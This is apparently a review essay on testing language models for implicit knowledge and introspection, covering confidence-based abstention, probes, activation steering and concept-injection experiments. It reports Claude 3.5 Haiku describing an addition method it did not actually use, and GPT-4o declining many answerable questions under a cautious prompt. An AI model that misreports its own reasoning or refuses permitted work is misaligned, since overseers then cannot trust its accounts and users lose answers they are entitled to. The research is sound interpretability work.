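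The score can rest on very few answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.0 points on the task of comparing quantities, far above its 8.3 on learning words. That task has 88 items and Claude got 97.7% of them right, so it made only two mistakes. The published figures imply that it withdrew both of them and six of its 86 right answers:

2/2 − 6/86 = 100% − 7.0% = 93.0%.

If Claude had kept one of the two wrong answers, its score would have been 43.0. Assuming that the five tasks count equally, this alone would have lowered its average from 39.4 to 29.4 and moved it from first place to fourth. The result is still some evidence, since eight withdrawals made at random would have only a 0.7% chance of including both mistakes. But because there were only two mistakes, a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong answers Claude would withdraw runs from 16% to 100%. The score cannot be calculated for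 a model with no mistakes, such as R1 on four tasks.

Cacioli's figures don't support his further claim that the ranking by accuracy is largely the reverse of the ranking by this score. The two measures have a weak positive correlation of 0.16. He cites his earlier study of four small models as independent support, but he has since withdrawn that study's claim of an inverse relation.

### Caution and the three profiles

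The score also depends on the response criterion. Suppose that a model's doubts separate its right and wrong answers with a d′ of 1.5, and that only its readiness to withdraw varies:

| Readiness to withdraw | Right answers withdrawn | Wrong answers withdrawn | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.1% | 5.6% | 5.5 points |
| Moderate | 7% | 51% | 44 points |
| Very high | 92% | 99.8% | 7.8 points |

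If the model were right most of the time, these rows would fall into Cacioli's three profiles, even though it could judge its answers equally well in each. In the first profile, he thinks the model monitors its answers but does not act on the result. A model that could not monitor its answers would also keep everything, so the choices do not show which explanation is right. The profiles also depend on his cut-offs, since moving them by five points reclassifies nine or ten of the 20 models.

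The sample items state no penalty for a wrong answer or for withdrawing, so there is no correct threshold for withdrawing here. The sixth task does state payoffs. The model gets full credit if it answers directly and is right, half credit if it asks for a hint, and a quarter if it declines. Answering directly is therefore the best choice whenever the model has a better than even chance of being right. Cacioli counts Claude Sonnet 4.6 as failing to regulate itself because it answered 98.6% of the items directly, but it scored 0.910 on the task, so answering directly that often was probably close to the best strategy. R1 declined 98.6% of the items and scored 0.253.

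### Whether a bet is an indirect test

Monkeys can learn to bet without instructions, from the food they gain or lose. In an experiment by Morgan and colleagues, reviewed by Subias and colleagues, monkeys answered and then touched one of two icons. One guaranteed a small reward, while the other brought a larger gain after a right answer and a substantial loss after a wrong one. The monkeys generally chose the risky icon when they had answered correctly.

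In Cacioli's test, the model gains and loses nothing by betting, and its weights do not change afterwards. "Bet or no bet that your answer is correct?" is a request for the model to assess its answer, just like "Are you sure?", with two possible replies. The wager is therefore still a direct test of whether the model knows that it knows, and it shares the weakness of other self-reports: the model may reply as a person in the training text would. The Delegate Game is less direct, since the prompt never asks the model to rate its own answer. But the model still reads the situation as text, and the influence of surface cues suggests that it partly chose what would seem reasonable for such a question.

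A larger range of stakes can still make the reply more useful. In the pilot study *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet a fictional currency on their answers. About 99% of answers with bets of 40,000 coins or more were right, while those with tiny bets were much less reliable. Betting had no statistically significant effect on accuracy, but the size of the bet worked as a confidence scale with many levels. It could have done so even if the models did not want the coins.

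### Stated penalties

An experimenter can at least tell a model what a mistake costs. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses λ points and declining earns nothing, a model with a probability c of being right can expect c − λ(1 − c) points from answering. This is positive when

c > λ/(1 + λ).

If a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero and a wrong answer loses 10, the model should answer only if it is more than 91% sure. A confidence threshold of t requires a penalty of t/(1 − t), so a 90% threshold requires a penalty of nine points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes putting such a rule in the prompts of ordinary benchmarks.

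Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 and found that models kept answering almost every question. On a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was 51% when the penalty was 10 or more, so it should usually have declined. Its decisions were consistent with its stated confidence and the penalty only 19% of the time. If they had always been consistent, its score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, would have risen from −0.69 to about zero. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

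A researcher who looked only at whether GPT-5-nano declined to answer would have concluded that it could hardly tell when it was likely to be wrong. Its stated confidence was badly calibrated, but following it would still have led to better decisions than the model made. A strong habit of answering can hide doubts that a model would express if asked, so opting out is not always the more sensitive test.

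Other prompts can produce the opposite habit, frequent declining. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-way factual questions with a fifth option for declining. They told it that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, although all of them had a correct answer. Three other models also declined often enough to analyse, and the four models' rates ranged from 27% to 82%. Llama-3.1-70B declined only 4%. These differences may come from how developers trained the models to treat mistakes and refusals, but the experiment does not identify the cause.

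### Whether confidence drives the choice

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models use their confidence to decide when to decline. They first had GPT-4o answer the same questions without the option to decline, and recorded the probability it gave to its chosen answer. Once adjusted for calibration, this probability was a much better predictor than question difficulty of which questions GPT-4o would later decline. The model was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

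GPT-4o's choices about which questions to answer used only part of the information in its probabilities. It answered 43% of the questions, and its accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. On a separate set of questions, its probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an area under the type-2 ROC curve of 0.90. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, keeping the 43% of answers with the highest probability should have given an accuracy above 90%.

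To test for a causal effect, they changed the activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B, while it was answering. They took 25 questions on which the model had strongly preferred its best answer to declining, and 25 on which the preference was weak. They then computed the average difference in activations between the two groups and added or subtracted this vector on 500 new questions. Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions normally, 66.5% when they pushed its activations furthest towards the weak-preference group, and 7.0% when they pushed them furthest the other way.

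The intervention clearly changed the decision, but it is less clear that it did so by changing confidence. Kumaran and colleagues selected the questions for building the vector by how much more probability the model gave to its best answer than to declining. The vector may therefore represent readiness to decline as much as doubt about the answer. Their further analysis attributes 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from declining to answering. But Gemma always gave the most probable option, so this shift is largely the decision itself and cannot independently explain it. A stricter test would build the vector from questions the model had answered with no option to decline.

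In another experiment, they told the model to decline if its confidence was below a stated percentage. All four models declined more often as this threshold rose, although Gemma needed a reworded prompt. GPT-4o was more cautious than instructed. On questions where its confidence was 80%, it declined half the time at a threshold of about 46%. By contrast, Wang's models had to work out the threshold from a penalty, and they hardly responded to it.

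Kumaran and colleagues also showed each model its earlier answer and asked how likely it was to be correct, in words from "no chance" to "almost certain". These ratings separated right from wrong answers less well than the answers' probabilities did. But in all four models, the ratings helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after allowing for the probabilities. The self-report and the decision to decline therefore seem to share something that the answer's probability doesn't capture, possibly including some of the same mistakes. If so, agreement between self-report and declining is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests.

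## What changes when the examiner can read a model's internals?

A psychologist who tests for implicit knowledge must rely almost entirely on behaviour. With an open model, one whose developer has released the weights, an examiner can also compute the probability the model gives to any sentence, record its activations at every layer, and change those activations while the model answers.

Access to a model's internals matters most for Shanks and St. John's information criterion. In the grammar experiments, nobody could look inside a subject to see whether the answers came from knowledge of the grammar or of a few letter pairs. An examiner can at least begin to check this in a model.

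### Two scores for the same sentence

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways of finding out what a model knows about English. To test whether a model knows that "The keys to the cabinet" takes a plural verb, an examiner can give the model those words and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. Or the examiner can quote the words and ask which word is most likely to come next. To answer, the model must know the grammar and also report on it.

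Hu and Levy compared the probabilities models assign to words with the answers they give when prompted. They tested six models, the most recent from the GPT-3.5 series, on tasks that ranged from predicting the last word of a sentence to choosing which of two sentences was better English. Probabilities nearly always did at least as well as prompted answers. The two agreed less as the questions became less like plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a prompted question does not show that the model lacks the knowledge.

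Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, repeated the comparison on 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion weights. They used 1,048 minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one feature that makes one grammatical and the other not, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is". The first score was

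log P(S1) − log P(S2),

where S1 is the grammatical sentence and S2 the ungrammatical one. A positive score means that the model finds the grammatical sentence more probable. Song and colleagues call this the direct score, although in psychologists' terms it is an indirect test.

For the second score, Song and colleagues asked the model about the sentences in eight ways. Some questions were about which sentence was better or more acceptable, and one was "Which sentence are you, as a large language model, more likely to produce?" The model had to reply "1" or "2". They compared the probabilities of the two replies and averaged over both orders of the options to offset any bias towards one number.

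All the models scored above chance by both methods, and most scored high, but the two methods often got different pairs wrong. Song and colleagues found that the agreement between the methods' answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

Suppose that each method is right on 85% of pairs. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of pairs. A kappa of 0.25 means that their actual agreement is a quarter of the way from 74.5% to 100%, or about 81%. The prompted answers are then wrong on only about a third of the pairs that the probabilities get wrong.

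Song and colleagues describe this as a dissociation between the "explicit" knowledge in a model's answers and the "implicit" knowledge in its probabilities. It differs from the human dissociation, in which people's performance shows more knowledge than their reports do. In the example, the probabilities are right and the answer is wrong on nearly 10% of pairs, and the reverse happens equally often. Among the real models, those with fewer than 70 billion weights did better when scored by their probabilities, while the larger ones did better when asked, so only the smaller models fit the usual description of implicit knowledge.

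### Comparing a model with its near-twin

A model's answers should correlate with its own probabilities if it uses them when answering, but the two would also correlate if both merely reflected what is good English. A correlation alone therefore doesn't show that the model has privileged access, meaning that it can report something about itself better than an outside observer or a similar model could. Binder and colleagues found that fine-tuned models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it. Song and colleagues object that the models differed in other ways that could explain the advantage.

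Song and colleagues tested whether model A's answers predict A's probabilities better than they predict those of a nearly identical model B. The most similar models were versions of OLMo 2 that its developers had trained on the same data in a different order. Song and colleagues left out the pairs on which more than 95% of the models agreed, since those pairs could not be used to tell the models apart, and kept the remaining 294.

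Song and colleagues then repeated the test on word prediction, in case grammar was too hard to introspect about. Each of 4,000 items had an opening and two possible last words. A quarter of the items came from Wikipedia, including one about Van Gogh "proposing" either "marriage" or "fielder", and another quarter came from news articles too recent to be in the models' training data. For the third set, they replaced each word of the news sentences with another of the same part of speech. For the fourth, they strung words together at random. Items in the last two sets have no correct answer, so two models could not agree on them by both being right.

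The table shows the results for the OLMo models alone:

| Items | Correlation of a model's answers with other OLMo models' probabilities | Change when the probabilities were its own |
|---|---|---|
| 294 disputed sentence pairs | 0.145 | −0.011 |
| All sentence pairs | 0.362 | +0.001 |
| Wikipedia | 0.354 | +0.007 |
| News | 0.395 | +0.003 |
| Nonsense sentences | 0.155 | +0.006 |
| Random words | 0.180 | +0.008 |

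None of the changes was statistically significant. A model's answers contain information about its own probabilities, but just as much about those of its sibling models.

Using twins makes the test fair, but it also makes privileged access hard to detect. Suppose a model's answers depend only on its own probabilities, plus enough noise that the two correlate at 0.35, and that its probabilities correlate at 0.95 with a twin's. Its answers should then correlate at 0.35 × 0.95 = 0.33 with the twin's probabilities. The difference between the two correlations would be less than 0.02, even though the model has perfect access to its own probabilities, and a test on eight models could easily miss it.

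In the comparison across all 21 models, which leaves more room for an advantage, a model's answers better predicted the probabilities of models more similar to it. After Song and colleagues adjusted for similarity, however, a model did no better at predicting itself, and the correlation was about 0.05 higher for models from other families. This adjustment also has a weakness, because it assumes that the linear trend among different models continues up to a similarity of exactly 1, the value for a model compared with itself. The results are strong evidence against large privileged access in these models, but the tests could have missed small effects. All 21 models date from 2024, and Song and colleagues accept that larger closed models might do better.

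### Whether string probability is what the model knows

Hu and Levy suggest treating a model's string probabilities as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. Linguists use these terms to separate what speakers know of their language from how they use it when, for example, they are tired or distracted. Roni Katzir rejects the distinction for language models. A person who makes an error in grammatical agreement can correct it with more time, but a model computes its next-word probabilities in a fixed way and can't use extra time, so he thinks its errors reflect what it knows. Hu and Levy reply that a model may have information that it can't use to answer a question. They also point out that giving a model examples in the prompt, or letting it reason in writing, can correct its errors.

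A more damaging objection is that a sentence's probability depends on many things besides grammar. Leivada and colleagues argue that if probability revealed grammatical knowledge, some level of it should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. People, after all, can judge a sentence without comparing it with another.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why there is no such level. In their account, a writer has a message m in mind, with probability P(m), and either writes it correctly or makes an error with a small probability ε. If there are K possible errors at each step, the probabilities of the correct sentence s and of a version s′ with one particular error are roughly

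P(s) ≈ P(m)(1 − ε) and P(s′) ≈ P(m) × ε(1 − ε)/K.

Dividing the first by the second gives K/ε. The message cancels out, so the comparison depends only on the error. This works only if both sentences express the same message. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge", because people seldom write about several moons.

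Hu and colleagues tested the account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence in an English minimal pair the higher probability about 80% of the time. When they pooled the sentences across pairs, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after they adjusted for length and word frequency.

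This supports the use of minimal pairs but also shows their limits. String probability depends on grammar, meaning and word frequency, so the examiner has to design each pair to differ only in grammar. The pairs that Song and colleagues used are unlikely to achieve this perfectly. Part of the low agreement may therefore come from differences in meaning or frequency that affected the probabilities but were irrelevant to a judgement of grammar. By the information criterion, that would weaken the evidence for a dissociation.

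In the study by Song and colleagues, the large models' answers about sentences were more accurate than judgments based on their string probabilities. This is also hard to reconcile with the idea that string probability is the true knowledge and an answer is only an imperfect reading of it, since an imperfect reading should not be more accurate than its source. It makes more sense to treat predicting text and answering questions about it as two tasks that draw on partly different information.

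### How a model added 36 and 59

A probability is still an output, though an unusually detailed one. Researchers have also tried to trace the computation that produces an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, March 2025), Anthropic examined how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, which are patterns of activity that each seem to represent something specific, and estimated how strongly each feature influenced the others.

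To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One used approximate sizes to estimate the sum at about 92. The other used only the last digits, and a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" led to a final digit of 5. Together the paths gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, the method children learn at school.

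Nothing in the model's behaviour would have exposed the mismatch, because the sum was right and the method it described does give 95. Even a mistake might not have helped, since a forgotten carry and a poor estimate could both produce 85. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a different process.

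This is a single example, though, and the model's report was partly right, because it did look up 6 + 9, much as people do from memory. The researchers traced how the model arrived at 95 but not how it arrived at its explanation, so their account of the explanation remains a conjecture. They also asked only one open question, the kind of direct test that misses the most knowledge in people. The model might have recognised the right description if given a choice of two.

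The tracing method also has gaps. Anthropic chose its case studies from those where the method worked, and it reports many others where it did not. According to a later post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the maps it produces also leave out the computations in the model's attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another.

Other work makes it more likely that models do not add in the schoolbook way. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and they proposed that the models add by a "clock" method, which combines angles. If the digits 0 to 9 are spaced evenly around a circle, 36 degrees apart, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn and another 180, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. Goodfire's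 *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a module in Llama 3.1 8B that also adds with circular representations. The model uses it to work out which month comes six months after August.

### What a probe can find

Tracing a computation is laborious. It is quicker to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a piece of information from a model's activations. An examiner who suspects that a model has learned one of Reber's grammars could record its activations on many strings, label each string grammatical or ungrammatical, and train a probe to predict each string's label from the activations.

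A probe may succeed because it has learned the grammar itself, even if the model never did. The activations normally preserve which letters the model has read, and a powerful probe could learn the rules from those letters.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how serious this problem is. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison they made up a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary got one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and kept it throughout. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so Hewitt and Liang reasoned that a probe could get them right only by memorising them. They called the difference between the two scores the probe's selectivity:

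| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe did almost as well on meaningless labels as on real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is little evidence about ELMo. The simpler linear probe was nearly as accurate on the real labels but did much worse on the meaningless ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents this comparison between real and meaningless labels as a baseline for probes today.

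The random labels are not a perfect control, because to memorise them a probe has to identify each word from the model's activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) therefore disputes the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. Its own method scored 74.5% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

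A control can be more informative if it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting where a state came from. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, so their performance did not depend on position alone.

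A probe for grammaticality may only be detecting which sentences are improbable. To test for this, *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) proposes training the probe on grammatical sentences with low probability and ungrammatical ones with high probability. If the probe only detects probability, this training should not help it recognise grammatical sentences elsewhere.

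### Changing the activations

A well-controlled probe shows that the information is present, but the model may never use it. To find out whether it does, the examiner has to change the information and see whether the behaviour changes. Psychologists cannot change one piece of a person's knowledge in this way.

Anthropic tested this by replacing a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. The feature was also active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, although the citation contained no explicit addition problem. The journal's volume numbers count the years since 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The model was therefore using the original feature to work out the year.

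The same method can show why a model reports that it doesn't know an answer. When asked which sport an unknown man, Michael Batkin, plays, the model responded that it could not find a record of him. The tracing suggested that features for being unable to answer are active by default and that recognising a famous name, such as Michael Jordan, suppresses them. When the researchers switched on the features for a known answer, the model named a sport for Batkin at random. When they asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model credited him with a famous one he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were active, and strongly suppressing them eventually made the model decline to answer.

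Here, the examiner wants to know whether the model answers "I don't know" because it lacks the answer, but the model seems to give this response partly because the name is unfamiliar. Unfamiliar names and missing answers usually occur together, so behaviour alone would rarely separate them. The information criterion describes this situation, with the name as I* and the answer as I.

Interventions can mislead as well. Anthropic often had to push features far beyond their normal strength to get an effect, and a model in that state may not work as it usually does. Switching on the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. A negative result is also hard to interpret, because the model usually computes an answer along several paths, and if the examiner blocks one, another may produce the same answer. A change can also affect more than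 the examiner intended, as may have happened when Kumaran and colleagues added the vector to Gemma's activations.

Interventions could help settle the oldest argument about what people learn in Reber's experiment. An examiner could fine-tune a model on grammatical strings, then find and remove the information in its activations about which letter pairs are legal. If the model could no longer classify new strings, it would have been relying on the pairs, and a fair direct test should cover them. If it still classified new strings well, the examiner would have reason to look for other knowledge, such as knowledge of letter positions or longer sequences.

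### When only the text is available

All of this requires access that the developers of most leading models do not give. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI removed access to arbitrary token probabilities from one of its GPT-3.5 models. Song and colleagues tested only open models because closed ones did not give the access they needed. Some companies return probabilities for the words a model has just written, which is enough for the confidence measures that Cacioli used but not for comparing the probabilities of two sentences the examiner chooses.

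An examiner who sees only text can estimate some of a model's word probabilities by repeated sampling, for example by having it continue "The keys to the cabinet" a thousand times and counting how often it writes "is" or "are". This does not work for whole sentences, because a particular sentence is far too improbable to turn up in the samples. Probes and interventions are impossible without access to the model's activations.

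An examiner who cannot read a model's internals has to work as psychologists do, inferring the knowledge from behaviour and designing better questions. In Ma and Xu's word-order task, for example, GPT-4o may have learned which content words went with which marker, or it may only have detected missing pairs. Ma and Xu had only the model's answers, but someone with its weights could look for a representation of the two sets of words and try removing it.

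## Does a language model have a part that does the reporting?

An examiner who finds knowledge inside a model still has to decide whether to call it implicit. Psychologists decide this for people by asking them, because they assume that a person has a system that can access what the person knows and put it into words. On that assumption, subjects who classify letter strings well but fail a sensitive test of report must have knowledge that this system does not reach. Without such a system, a failed report would show only that two of the subject's outputs differ.

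Psychologists have two main ideas of what the reporting system is. One is global workspace theory, in which the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for vision and movement, that work without awareness. A little information at a time enters a shared workspace, where every processor can use it, including those that produce speech. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) therefore treat the ability to report something as a key sign that a person is conscious of it. The other idea is a monitor, a second system that represents the state of the first.

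### A network that bets on another network

A simple recurrent network learns the structure of a sequence, but Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) argue in *Know thyself* that it does not know it has learned anything. They describe this knowledge as "in" the system but not "for" the system. They added a second network that monitors the first and bets on whether its answer is right.

In the grammar version, the first network receives a string of letters and outputs a reproduction of it, which is more accurate when the string resembles its training strings. A layer of comparator units subtracts each output from the matching input. The second network takes a weighted sum of these differences and makes a high or low bet. Pasquali and colleagues first trained the second network on random patterns to bet high when the first network's output matched its input. They then reset the first network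 and froze the second, so the second could bet on the first's output for material that neither had seen.

They simulated three experiments in which Persaud and colleagues had used betting as an awareness test. One involved a patient with blindsight, who can locate objects in a part of his visual field where he reports seeing nothing. For this simulation, 15 networks located clear stimuli and stimuli obscured by noise. In the grammar simulation, short training stood for learning without the rules, and long training for being told them. A bet counts as advantageous if it is high on a right answer or low on a wrong one:

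| Condition | Right answers | Advantageous bets | Right among high bets | Right among low bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision, noisy | 78.5% | 48.5% | 94% | 72% |
| Vision, clear | 80% | 66% | 92% | 66% |
| Grammar, short training | 72% | 56% | 81% | 65% |
| Grammar, long training | 98% | 65% | 99% | 96% |

Pasquali and colleagues conclude that the networks, like people, failed to bet advantageously in the noisy and short-training conditions. The last two columns, calculated from their results, cast doubt on this. With noisy stimuli, high bets were right much more often than low ones, so the knowledge was not implicit by the zero-correlation criterion. The share of advantageous bets was low because the networks used a cautious response criterion, betting high only 31% of the time. On faint stimuli, the patient was right on 67% of his high bets and 76% of his low bets, and only 32% of his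 bets were advantageous, compared with 48.5% of the networks' bets on noisy stimuli. The simulation therefore reproduced the overall failure to bet advantageously, but not the dissociation.

The third simulation modeled a gambling task in which people choose cards from four decks and learn to prefer the better decks before they learn to bet well. The second network took its input directly from the first network's internal units, and both learned during the task. When the second network learned slowly, its bets lagged behind the first network's choices, but when it learned quickly, they kept pace. A slow second network can therefore produce a dissociation between choices and bets even if the first network's knowledge is the same.

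"Unreported" has a clear meaning in these networks because the experimenters built the route from the first network to the betting units and can specify what information it carries.

### One output for everything

A language model uses the same next-token process to produce its answer to a question, its explanation, its confidence figure and any written reasoning. Developers do not build in a separate unit for betting. These outputs can still disagree. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers by one method and described another, and GPT-5-nano answered questions that it should have declined according to its own stated confidence.

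People's reports can also disagree with each other. For example, a subject who cannot state any rule may still recognise which letter pairs the rules allow. Psychologists usually explain this by saying that one test is less sensitive than the other. This assumes that both tests draw on the same reportable knowledge. In a model, the two answers might come from separate computations that share only the last step, choosing a word.

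A claim that a model's knowledge is "unreported" must therefore specify which kind of report is meant. Suppose a model gives low confidence to its wrong answers but defends each of them without reservation when asked to explain. It has reported its uncertainty in one way but not in the other. An examiner could require every kind of report to fail before calling knowledge implicit, but the verdict would then depend on how many kinds the examiner tried. The verdict would be more secure if one mechanism supplied all the reports. Several recent experiments have looked for a mechanism of this sort.

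### Adding a concept and asking about it

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model could report changes he made to its activations. To make a vector for "bread", he asked the model to tell him about bread, recorded its activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for other words. In a new conversation, he told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into it. He then added the vector at one layer and asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

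A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected an injected concept, named the concept, and claimed the detection before writing the word. Without the last condition, a model could notice the word in its own text and infer that something had put it there. This happened in one reply, where the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" out of place, and then reversed its denial. In another reply, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed.

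Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which newer models have since replaced, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. They never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection, so their true false-alarm rate is probably below 4%. Injection also did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

Explaining the set-up to the model made a large difference. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

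Lindsey accepts that injection puts the model in an unnatural situation. This is a serious limitation for research on implicit learning. The model may pass his test because the added activations do not fit the text it is reading. A grammar learned by fine-tuning is in the weights, and the activations it produces fit the strings, so there may be no mismatch to detect. A model could therefore pass the test and still be unable to report what it has learned.

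### Noticing and naming

Detecting an injection and naming the concept appear to be largely separate abilities. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Among coherent replies, Qwen3-235B detected up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 14% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B reached 32% and 13%. Neither model gave a false alarm, but the tests for this included only 30 and 50 trials.

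When Qwen named a wrong concept, the wrong answer was "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was not among the injected concepts, so this habit could not have produced correct answers by luck. It suggests that the model often detects something unusual and then guesses what it is.

Even if a model names the injected concept correctly, it may not have recognised it, because adding a vector for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread". Lederman and Mahowald therefore stopped the injection before Qwen began to reply. Qwen detected injections almost as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less when the injection was in the later layers. They conclude that the model names the concept because the injection continues during the reply. However, stopping the injection made no significant difference in layers 20 to 40, which include those where their other controls gave the best evidence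 of detection, so continued injection cannot fully explain the naming there.

The timing of the answers supports their view better. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's reply, whatever the injection layer. Correct guesses came later, after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words for injections at layer 35.

The study's other controls weaken the evidence for detection itself. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say it had received one itself. At one of the better layers, with a strong injection, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported its own injected thoughts more often than this at the same layer, so a tendency to accept strange suggestions probably explains some of the detections but not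 all.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Latent Introspection* that detection does depend on the concept. Qwen-32B identified "programming" in 99.7% of the trials in which they had injected it, but hardly ever identified "cats" or "bread". However, the model also answered "programming" in 43% of trials with other concepts, so the 99.7% is less impressive than it looks. The result for "love" is better evidence, because although the model chose it in only 39% of the trials where it was correct, this was eight times as often as in other trials. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can make a concept more probable without the model having recognised it.

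In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injections. Some features in the later layers favour the answer "No" by default. An injection activates features in earlier layers that suppress these later features, allowing the model to answer "Yes". Different concepts activate different early features, but these act on the same set of later ones. Naming the concept relies mostly on other mechanisms, in still later layers. The base version of Gemma, trained only to predict text, reported detecting a thought about 40% of the time with or without an injection.

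The default "No" may hide much of what the model can detect. Macar and colleagues removed a direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, the altered model's sensitivity is

d′ = z(0.638) − z(0.073) ≈ 1.8.

If a model had the same sensitivity but detected only 10.8% of injections, it would give a false alarm in about 0.1% of trials, which would appear as zero in most experiments. The whole change could therefore be in the response criterion.

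Lederman and Mahowald found a related effect in trials where their models denied that there had been an injection. When they read the middle layers as if those layers were the model's output, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in trials without an injection. The later layers then suppressed this signal. These models resemble a cautious human subject, who has some evidence but says "no", more than one whose knowledge never reaches the reporting system.

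### A space for words the model could say

Lindsey also worked on the closest thing so far to a general reporting mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activations that dispose a model to say a particular word, either at once or later. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a layer's activations h affects the final layer, and averages this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts:

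J = average of ∂h(final)/∂h.

Multiplying the current activations by J and converting the result to word scores, as the model does in its last step, produces a ranked list of words. The averaging is meant to pick out concepts that the model could talk about in many situations and leave out those that affect its words in only one. Gurnee and colleagues found about 25 of these word directions active at a time, and they call the space of such combinations the J-space. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in activations at any layer.

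Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the model was about to output "soccer" as the sport it had thought of. When they replaced the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, it output "rugby". They also made vectors for whole concepts using Lindsey's method and split each into the part inside the J-space and the part outside. Replacing the inside part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the outside part did so in only 5%, although that part contained about 93% of the vector's variation and they had scaled both changes to the same size.

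This result is partly circular, because the lens selects activations for their effect on words. The more surprising result is that the same activations take part in reasoning the model does not write down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 90 questions of this kind, they found the representation of the unspoken step without using the lens and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Replacing the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, and replacing the outside part did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when they prevented the change from reaching the J-space by another path.

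Other tasks hardly used the J-space. Given a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 normally named Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it named Victor Hugo and said that the passage was in French, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

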